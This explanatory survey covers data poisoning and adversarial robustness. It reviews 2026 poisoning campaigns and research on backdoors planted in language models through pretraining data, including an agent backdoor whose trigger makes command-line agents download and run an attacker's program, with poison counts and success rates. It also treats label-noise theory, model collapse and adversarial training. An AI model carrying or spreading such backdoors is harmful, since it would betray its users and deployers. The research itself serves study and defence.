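Both numbers depend on the sites accepting the posts, and some would block them. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and tested only one set of filters, so an attacker's odds may be worse at a company with stricter ones. They also tried advertisements, but these failed because the page that the crawler saves doesn't include their text.

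### The campaigns of 2026

In January 2026, a group of activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to help sabotage AI models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project gives owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. The group considers machine intelligence a threat to the human species and wants to damage it. According to Red Hot Cyber, which cites The Register, five people are involved, some of them employees of major American AI companies.

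A Reddit group about data poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Some people try to influence AI systems in order to sell products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes peptide companies that spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence what the two systems tell their users.

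None of these reports shows an effect on a trained model. According to AdNews, coordinated groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that President Trump had died of rabies. Mirchandani (2026), in *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI*, also reports that the assistant presented a fabricated story as true. But a search assistant reads web pages when someone asks it a question, so it can repeat a hoax that was never in its training data.

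The same goes for a stunt that Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents as poisoning. A journalist invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website, and leading chatbots were repeating the story less than 24 hours later. Developers don't pretrain and release a large model in a day, so the chatbots were almost certainly looking the page up.

So far there is no public evidence that the campaigns have worked. This doesn't prove that they have failed, because a developer who noticed a slight decline in a model's programming ability might never trace it to one source and might not announce the decline.

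### Two hundred and fifty documents

Access to training data is only useful to an attacker who can insert enough poisoned data. Researchers measure the amount as a *poison rate*, the poisoned share of the training set, or a *poison count*, the number of poisoned documents or examples. Before 2025, they mostly thought in rates. Larger models train on more text, so if an attacker needs a fixed rate, larger models should be harder to poison.

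Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

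The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled.

With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every size. With 100, the attack didn't work. The amount of clean text made little difference, and the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in small and large models. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the successful poison rate was

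(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of the data, the rate in an earlier pretraining experiment, would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents in the largest training set.

The number of poisoned samples needed is "near-constant" only to the precision of the counts the experiment tested. The smallest sufficient number could be 110 for one model and 240 for another, and the experiment wouldn't detect the difference. Still, that difference is small compared with the variation in the amount of clean text, which is more than 20-fold.

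Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the extra clean text. They also argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger training set gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that defenders should stop relying on data-set size alone for protection.

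The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in their other experiments. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1 or 5 percent of the data. They then planted a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by *fine-tuning* it, or training the finished model further on a small set of examples. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the backdoor work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

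An important limit of the result is that gibberish, though easy to teach and measure, isn't what most attackers would want. Someone could use it to make a model useless on a chosen subject, but not to steal anything.

Second, Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during and right after pretraining, before any post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Simulated post-training weakened it much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut its success rate to below 30 percent, and a larger set cut the rate in the 6.9-billion-parameter model to near zero. But these examples showed German questions with English answers, so they directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples this way.

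The same study inspired Poison Fountain, according to Red Hot Cyber, but it supports the project less than its organisers seem to think. The study's 250 documents all taught the model the same narrow association. Poison Fountain spreads miscellaneous bugs in the hope of making models worse in general, and overall quality depends much more on the share of bad data than on the number of bad documents.

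### Backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built command-line agents, which are language models whose output a program runs as commands on a computer. They tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor in these agents, and it made the agents download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens with a poison rate of 0.1 percent. They then turned the models into agents through post-training on entirely clean data.

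They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that could turn up in the victim's own request. They gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and had it answer every request 32 times. These are the average success rates over three training runs, after all post-training:

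| Parameters | Ordinary text, one attempt | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The one-attempt figure is the share of all answers that contained the malicious command. The other is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers did. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the second figure would be

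1 − (1 − p)³²

For the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, p is 1.8 percent. The formula gives a 44 percent chance that a request sets off the backdoor at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5 percent of requests did. The chance per try must therefore vary widely between requests. Those that set off the backdoor at least once did so in roughly 17 percent of tries.

Hu and colleagues emphasise the success rate over 32 attempts, about 92 percent, because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That emphasis is reasonable when the attacker can reach many users. Someone who makes a single request faces the one-attempt risk, which is closer to one in two.

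Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on tests of ability, and they produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of answers to rare-string requests without the trigger.

The results varied widely between training runs, though. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24 to 84 percent in 32 attempts. The table shows the more effective of two ways of writing the poison, and the best average with the other was 3.2 percent.

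Success fell steeply with less poison. Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for the largest model with the rare trigger, using one training run at each rate. At 0.1 percent, the success rate was 20 percent in 32 attempts and 4 percent in one. At 0.01 percent, or 50,000 documents, the figures were 0.8 and 0.04 percent. At 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, they were 1.4 and 0.07 percent. This small rise is probably noise, since less poison can hardly have helped. With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger they tried.

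### Does size help the attacker?

Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size, while Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size. These results are compatible because the experiments held different things fixed. Hu and colleagues' three main models had training sets of the same size with the same number of poisoned documents, so only model size changed. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean text along with model size. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document and clean text dilutes the poison, the two effects could cancel out in Souly and colleagues' experiment but not in Hu and colleagues'.

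One result counts against this explanation. When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the clean text for a model of fixed size, the attack worked about as well, so there may have been little dilution to cancel. Perhaps gibberish is so easy to learn that 250 documents are enough for any model of the sizes they tested.

The agent backdoor is more demanding because it has to carry over into a chat format that the poison never used, and then survive clean training. Right after pretraining, success with the ordinary-text trigger was 8.0, 2.9 and 30.2 percent in 32 attempts, from the smallest model to the largest. Success rose steadily with model size only after post-training. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping a rare association and applying it in a new setting.

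The number 250 doesn't carry over, partly because documents differ in length. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 percent of 100 billion tokens, an average of about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain only an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. But all 2,500 together contain slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, and the backdoor they planted still worked on just 1.4 percent of requests in 32 attempts. How much poison an attacker needs evidently depends a lot on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

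It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed for an agent backdoor stays constant as models and datasets grow. The closest test is one run at each of two model sizes, both with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 percent in 32 attempts, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached 0.8 percent. This looks like dilution and goes against the idea that larger models are always easier to poison, but identical runs differ too much to rely on this result.

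### False claims without a trigger

An attacker who wants to spread a falsehood may not need a backdoor. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of a public pretraining collection with medical misinformation written by a language model. Poisoning 0.001 percent of the training data was enough to increase harmful medical content in the trained models' output by 4.8 percent, although the models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that meant a million tokens of vaccine misinformation, or about 2,000 articles, which cost around $5 to generate. The effect is much weaker than the one a working backdoor has on its victims, but it can reach anyone who asks about the subject.

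Graf and colleagues planted a milder claim, that one company's products are better than a rival's. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave the favoured company's version of a sentence the higher probability. Before post-training, a poison rate of 0.001 percent shifted this figure by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

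Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens of training text per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate the largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Their results therefore don't show that larger models are easier to poison. Runs with similar amounts of poison had similar results. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01 percent trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. A 709-million-parameter model at a tenth of that rate trained on about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1. This supports Souly and colleagues' view that the count matters more than the rate, and the evidence comes from a different behaviour measured in a different way.

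After clean post-training, the largest model kept less of the effect than the smallest, the opposite of the pattern Hu and colleagues found. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. The results could differ because these models were smaller, because the post-training was different, or because a mild preference is different from a fixed response to a trigger. None of these pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so they can't show which pattern holds for the far larger models that companies now sell.

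## How data-set quality limits what a model can learn

Bad data does not always produce a bad model, despite the saying "garbage in, garbage out." A learner can recover a rule almost perfectly from data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong. Under other conditions, 5 percent of bad data sets a minimum error that no amount of further data can reduce. The outcome depends on whether the data still allows the learner to tell one possible state of the world from another.

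A learner has only its data and its built-in assumptions, such as which rules it considers and which it prefers. If two worlds would produce the same data with the same probabilities, but the right answers differ on a share d of all inputs, the learner behaves the same way in both. Any answer it gives on an input where the worlds differ is wrong in at least one of them, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least d. Any algorithm, with any amount of data, therefore has an error rate of at least d/2 in at least one of the worlds.

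### Random label noise

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied two-class problems in which each label has the same probability η, below one half, of being flipped. If η is 20 percent, about 80 percent of the labels on any kind of input are still right. A learner that sees enough examples of each kind can take the majority label.

Most inputs in a real data set occur only once, so a learner can't take a vote on each. It can instead pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this works. A rule disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. If the rule's true error is R, it disagrees with this share of the noisy labels:

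η + (1 − 2η)R

At 20 percent noise, the correct rule disagrees with 20 percent of the labels, and a rule with a true error of 10 percent disagrees with 26 percent. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 6, but the correct rule still disagrees with fewer labels.

Because the gap is smaller, the learner needs more data to see it. With K candidate rules, one of them correct, this many examples are enough to get the error below γ, except with probability p:

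2 ln(2K/p) / (γ²(1 − 2η)²)

When 20 percent of the labels are wrong, about 42,500 examples are enough to choose a rule from a million candidates with 99 percent confidence that its error is below 5 percent. With 45 percent wrong, the number rises to about 1.5 million. At 50 percent the labels are random, and the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out that no amount of computation can then recover the rule.

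Even with enough data, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take impractically long, although some families of rules can be learned faster. Human errors also vary with the input, since annotators mislabel hard examples more often than easy ones. The majority label is still right as long as the error rate stays below one half for every kind of input. But if most annotators make the same mistake about some kind of input, the majority label is wrong, and collecting more labels from them won't correct it.

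Suppose chance picks 20 percent of the labels and an attacker decides which of those to flip. Diochnos proves that this is no harder for the learner than random label noise. If the attacker flips all of them, the result is random noise. Each label the attacker leaves alone removes one disagreement from the correct rule's count and at most one from any other rule's, so the correct rule compares at least as well with the others as it would under random noise. To do more harm, the attacker would have to choose which labels can be flipped.

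### Choosing which labels to flip

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 kinds of input with 101 examples of each, and the learner gives every kind its majority label. Now suppose 20 percent of the labels, or 20,200, are wrong. If the errors are random, each kind gets about 20 wrong labels, and the probability that even one kind gets the 51 needed to change its majority is less than one in a million. But an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can flip 51 in each of 396 kinds, which makes the learner wrong on 39.6 percent of inputs.

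A more sophisticated learning algorithm can't guarantee better results. Suppose two possible worlds differ only in the correct label for one common kind of input, which makes up 40 percent of all inputs. In either world, an attacker flips half of the labels on that kind, or 20 percent of all labels, so the training data show an even split in both. A learner that must give one answer for that kind of input will be wrong on 40 percent of all inputs in one of the worlds.

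### Kearns and Li's theorem

An attacker who can write whole examples, inputs included, might seem more dangerous than one who can only flip labels. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out the limit for this case. Each training example is honest with probability 1 − β, and otherwise an attacker supplies anything at all. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below

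β/(1 − β)

for every distribution of inputs. The theorem needs only that some candidate rules agree on certain inputs and disagree on others, which nearly any problem satisfies. If 5 percent of the examples are malicious, the limit is about 5.3 percent.

The proof uses two worlds again. Suppose a spam filter receives only newsletters and invoices, and one message in 19 is an invoice. Newsletters are legitimate in both worlds. Invoices are spam in world A and legitimate in world B. The attacker controls 5 percent of the training examples and uses all of them for invoices with the wrong label. Out of 1,000 examples, 50 are the attacker's and 950 are honest, including 50 invoices with the right label. In both worlds the filter therefore learns from 900 newsletters, 50 invoices labelled spam and 50 labelled legitimate, give or take random variation. Whichever label it gives invoices is wrong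 in one of the worlds, where it misclassifies 1/19 of the mail, or 5.3 percent.

Kearns and Li allow their attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner's internal state, but the attacker in their proof uses neither and submits the same wrong example repeatedly.

The limit applies only to learners that must give each input a fixed answer. A filter that flipped a coin for each invoice would be wrong on only half of them in either world. This theorem therefore doesn't hold for rules that flip coins, although Kearns and Li remark that their results do. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proves that such rules can get arbitrarily close to half the limit, or 2.6 percent when β is 5 percent, using a reasonable number of examples, and that no learner can do better. Blanc also shows that a fixed rule falls short of this only when some inputs, such as the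 invoices, are common. If every input is rare, the learner can flip all its coins in advance, which gives a fixed rule that does about as well.

The label-flipping attacker can do more damage than Kearns and Li's, despite having no control over the inputs. Chance decides which honest examples Kearns and Li's attacker replaces, so the attacker mostly adds wrong votes. Someone who picks the labels removes a right vote and adds a wrong one with each flip, exactly where the vote is close. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare attackers who corrupt a random subset with attackers who choose it. With 20 percent of the data corrupted, the lowest errors a learner can guarantee are:

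| Who controls the corrupted 20 percent | Fixed rule | Rule that may flip coins |
|---|---|---|
| Chance picks the labels and flips them | near 0 | near 0 |
| Chance picks the examples, the attacker rewrites them | 25% | 12.5% |
| The attacker picks the labels and flips them | 40% | 20% |
| The attacker picks the examples and rewrites them | 40% | 30% |

These figures assume unlimited computing time. When time is limited and the learner is built for one known distribution of inputs, it can matter far more whether an attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some problems can be learned efficiently when a given share of the examples is corrupted at random, but not when an attacker chooses where to place a thousandth as much corruption.

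Only some real attackers can choose which honest examples disappear from a data set. Someone who buys the expired domain that hosted a particular picture can replace that example, while someone who posts comments on other people's web pages adds examples without choosing which honest ones are lost.

These limits all apply to the best possible learner, and ordinary learners can do much worse. When 1 percent of the training data is malicious, the theorem gives an error of about 1 percent, but Nelson and colleagues used that share of attack messages to make SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail.

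### How poison lowers a language model's quality

Worst-case limits don't say how much a typical model suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this for language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They inserted poisoned chats into web text at various rates. Each chat contained a trigger followed by random characters or, in other runs, by French text. They then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned model of the same design at the same point in training. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law in the poison rate β:

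Δ ≈ C·β^a

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the poison rate falls. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, but only to a tenth if a is 1.

Theory predicts that, for a smooth loss, the error added by poisoning grows with the square of β, the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Suppose a model estimates an average from honest values centred on 0, and the poisoned values are all 10. The estimate moves to 10β, and the squared error rises by 100β². The same scaling holds for any smooth loss because training on clean data leaves the parameters at a minimum, poison shifts them by an amount proportional to β, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the distance from it.

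The measured exponents differed from 2 and changed during training. They started near 1 in all the models, then fell in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones. They started near 1 because a model that hasn't finished training is still on the side of the valley, where a small push changes the height in proportion to the size of the push. This doesn't explain the fractional exponents above 1 later in training.

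For those, Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on *heavy tails*, meaning that rare, extreme values carry much of the information. A learner can protect itself by clipping every value at some level τ, but then it loses part of the honest signal. If the chance of a value above u falls as u^(−q), clipping shifts the estimate by an amount proportional to τ^(−(q−1)), while poison shifts it by an amount proportional to βτ. The best compromise raises τ as β falls, and the resulting loss is proportional to

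β^(2 − 2/q)

The exponent is 1 for q = 2 and 1.5 for q = 4. It approaches 2 only as the tails become very light.

Halder and colleagues argue that stopping a language model's pretraining after a finite time has an effect similar to this kind of clipping, which nobody applies in pretraining. Training makes rapid progress in directions where the loss is steeply curved and little progress in flat ones, so a longer run corresponds to a higher clipping level. They found signs of the required heavy tail in one model with 168 million parameters. They call the link to real training a hypothesis, and several of its assumptions are untested.

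Their results also give a reason not to extend the power law to very low poison rates. In a version of their model with many parameters and little data for each, the exponent is instead q/(q + 2), or 0.5 for q = 2. In that version, there are too few clean examples to outweigh even one poisoned example on the parameters it affects, so even very little poison does noticeable harm somewhere in the model.

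The same idea may explain why overall quality depends on the poison rate while a backdoor can depend on the poison count, as Souly and colleagues found. Perplexity on clean text is an average over ordinary inputs, and both poisoned and clean documents affect what the model learns about those, so their proportions matter. A rare trigger almost never appears in clean documents, so adding another billion of them gives the model almost no evidence against what it learned about the trigger from the poison. The number of poisoned documents therefore matters more than their share. This is compatible with Kearns and Li's theorem, which counts errors on ordinary inputs, where a backdoor causes hardly any.

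### Wrong labels in test sets

Bad labels also affect what developers believe about their models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels and had crowd workers review the flagged examples. About half of the flags were real errors. From these, they estimated an average error rate of 3.3 percent across the test sets, and 6 percent for ImageNet's validation set. Both figures are lower bounds because the workers didn't review the unflagged examples.

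Labelling errors in a test set can change which model scores best. Northcutt and colleagues found that on the ImageNet examples whose labels they had corrected, a small network, ResNet-18, did better than the larger ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 scored higher on the original labels. A likely reason is that the labelling mistakes follow patterns and the larger network had learned them. If the errors were random, the formula for label noise would apply to the test as well, and two-class scores would move closer together without changing order. In a test set with somewhat more of the patterned mistakes, a developer who trusted the labels would choose the worse model.

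### Filtering text for quality

Language-model developers discard most of the web text they collect, and there is good evidence that this helps. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had a language model grade web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and used it to select 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. With the same amount of training, a model's score rose from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

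Many of the discarded pages were uninformative about what exams cover, though not necessarily false, so part of the gain comes from matching the training text to the test. "Quality" in this sense depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

How strictly to filter a data set also depends on how long the model will train. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied models that match images to text. Strict filtering was best for short training runs. In longer runs, it meant the model trained repeatedly on the same few good examples and learned less each time, so a looser filter worked better.

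Removing bad text from training data can backfire. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic at first, but it also made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. With a moderate amount, the corrected model was less toxic than one trained without any. The forum posts accurately show how some people write, and a model trained without abusive text has little information about what to avoid.

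### Training on the output of other models

As models write more of the web, their output ends up in the training data of later models. Output that nobody checks can't contain more information about the world than the model that produced it, and it usually contains less.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that when each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, rare events disappear first and the output eventually has little resemblance to the original data. Rare events disappear because a finite sample often misses them, and the next model is then not trained on them. For example, if you draw 100 values from a bell curve, fit a new curve with the sample's mean and variance, and repeat the process from the new curve, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent each time. It falls to 37 percent of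 the original after 100 generations and below 1 percent after 500. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on the output of the one before. Quality fell over the generations, but much less when they kept 10 percent of the original text in each round.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that nobody deletes the old internet when new text appears. If each generation trains on the original data plus all the output so far, the damage stays bounded. In a linear regression model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first one's. Accumulating the data multiplies it by

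1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. They saw the same contrast in small models of text, molecules and images.

The two results are compatible, since one team mostly discarded the real data and the other kept it. It is harder to say which is closer to the future of the web. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) found that quality declined slowly instead of collapsing when developers accumulate everything but can train on only a fixed amount. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic. It proves for a regression model that if even a small constant share of the data comes from a flawed source, adding more data eventually stops helping. Some of the dispute comes from different uses of "collapse", which means in that paper that progress stalls, but for Shumailov and colleagues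 that the model degrades severely.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found that models can improve by training on generated data if something selects the good examples, even imperfectly. A program that tests whether generated code runs correctly supplies information that the model didn't have. So do the rules of a game, which is how programs such as AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves, without any human games.

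### Models that outperform their data

Some models outperform the people or models that supplied their training examples, which seems to contradict "garbage in, garbage out". In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong "student" models on labels from weaker "teacher" models. They compared the teacher's accuracy with the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels, and measured how much of that gap the student closed. For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent, the student gets 75 percent and correct labels would have brought the student to 90 percent, the student has closed half the gap.

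Students usually beat their teachers. On language tasks, they typically closed about a quarter of the gap when the difference in size between teacher and student was largest. This rose to nearly 80 percent when the training method favored the student's own confident answers over the teacher's. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and for chess puzzles when the teacher was far weaker than the student.

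The student had already learned a great deal about language in pretraining, so the teacher's labels mainly had to indicate which task to perform. The student could ignore mistakes that looked random to it, as Angluin and Laird's learner can, but it could also pick up mistakes that followed a pattern simple enough to learn.

Chess is a cleaner test because the model can start with no other knowledge. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on online games by players rated up to 1000, a modest amateur level. When they made it always choose its most probable move, it played at a rating of around 1500. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position and the rest are split among many worse moves. No single player is reliable, but the most common move is the best one, so a model that always picks it plays better than any of them. If the other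 60 percent all make the same mistake, the model makes it every time. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the data.

A model can be more accurate than the individual labels it is trained on and more skilled than the people it imitates. But if two possible sets of correct answers fit equally well with everything that goes into the model, including its pretraining, its built-in assumptions and any outside checks, no training method can guarantee an error rate below half the share of inputs on which the two sets differ. Scattered mistakes rarely create this ambiguity, because the rest of the data contradicts them. An attacker can create it deliberately by placing false examples where little else in the data bears on the answer.

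## Training and certifying classifiers against adversarial examples

Designers can defend a classifier with adversarial training and then estimate its robustness by attacking it again, or they can seek a certificate for each prediction, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size will change it. Adversarial training generally gives higher measured accuracy when large perturbations are allowed, but only a proof rules out attacks within the size limit that nobody has thought of yet.

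### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the examples as they are. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each example:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change to an input for a fixed classifier. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding the classifier for which such changes do the least harm.

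The training loop alternates between attacking images and updating the network. For each batch, it holds the parameters fixed and runs projected gradient descent on the images. It then holds the attacked images fixed, pairs them with their original labels and updates the parameters with one ordinary training step. It has to repeat the attack each time the same images come up, because the network has changed. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the attack took seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point.

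Each step of adversarial training treats the worst change to an image as fixed, even though that change depends on the network's parameters, so it isn't obvious that the method works. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies treating the change as fixed if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

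The tilted decision boundary shows what the procedure changes. There, the classifier used the sign of a + kb, with a equal to 1 or −1 depending on the class and b always 0. Ordinary training never adjusts k, because b is zero in every example, so a bad starting value such as 10 stays where it is. Now let an attacker move each measurement by up to 0.2. The worst score for an example of the first class is

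1 − 0.2(1 + |k|)

which is −1.2 when k is 10, so the classifier gets it wrong. In the attacked examples b is no longer zero, so training on them does adjust k. It pushes k towards 0, where the worst score is 0.8.

Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large perturbation budget, it learned to handle only the narrow range of changes that attack produces and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify unaltered images.

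Even when it works, adversarial training requires much more computation than ordinary training. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the usual ten attack steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 87.3 percent on CIFAR-10, while the same network design reached 95.2 percent with ordinary training.

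### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the network and the defence. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which means that adversarial examples still existed but an attack that followed the slope of the loss couldn't find them.

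Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent doesn't move. But rounding barely alters the picture, so the attacker can still apply it when running the image through the network and ignore it only when computing the slope. The slopes are then slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps.

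Other defences altered the input at random, so the slope differed each time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the slope over many random draws, the same technique that produced the turtle a classifier labelled "rifle". Still other defences passed the input through a long loop of computations, which made the slope vanish or explode. The attackers reformulated the search to bypass the loop.

When each defence was tested alone, these attacks cut accuracy to 9 percent or less for six of the seven, and to 55 percent for the other. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47 percent accuracy under the attacks, in line with its published claims.

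An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The seven failures show why evaluators insist on adaptive attacks and why they are hard to do well. A defender would have to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the defence.

Athalye and colleagues listed some warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as one-step attacks beating many-step ones, attacks without access to the gradient beating attacks with it, and attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget sometimes failing. They cautioned that the list might not catch every case, but according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. A defence that adds random noise inside the network can pass the checks even though its apparent robustness comes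 from obfuscated gradients.

The problem has persisted. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews recent work on diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. The method's measured robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of its random outputs. The paper also cites evidence that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some training settings.

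### A standard test

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that evaluators could run a strong test without tuning it to each defence. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, starting with large steps, then halving them when progress stalls and resuming from the best point found so far. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses random search instead of gradients, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it.

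The two gradient-descent attacks differ in the loss they try to increase. One uses the ordinary loss, whose slope contains the factor p − y, as it did for the link-counting spam filter. If a network is so confident in the correct class that the computer rounds p to 1, the slope is zero and the attack stalls. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. The other attack therefore divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the constant cancels out. One CIFAR-10 network with a published robust accuracy of 31.4 percent kept 89.48 percent accuracy under the first attack and 0 percent under the second.

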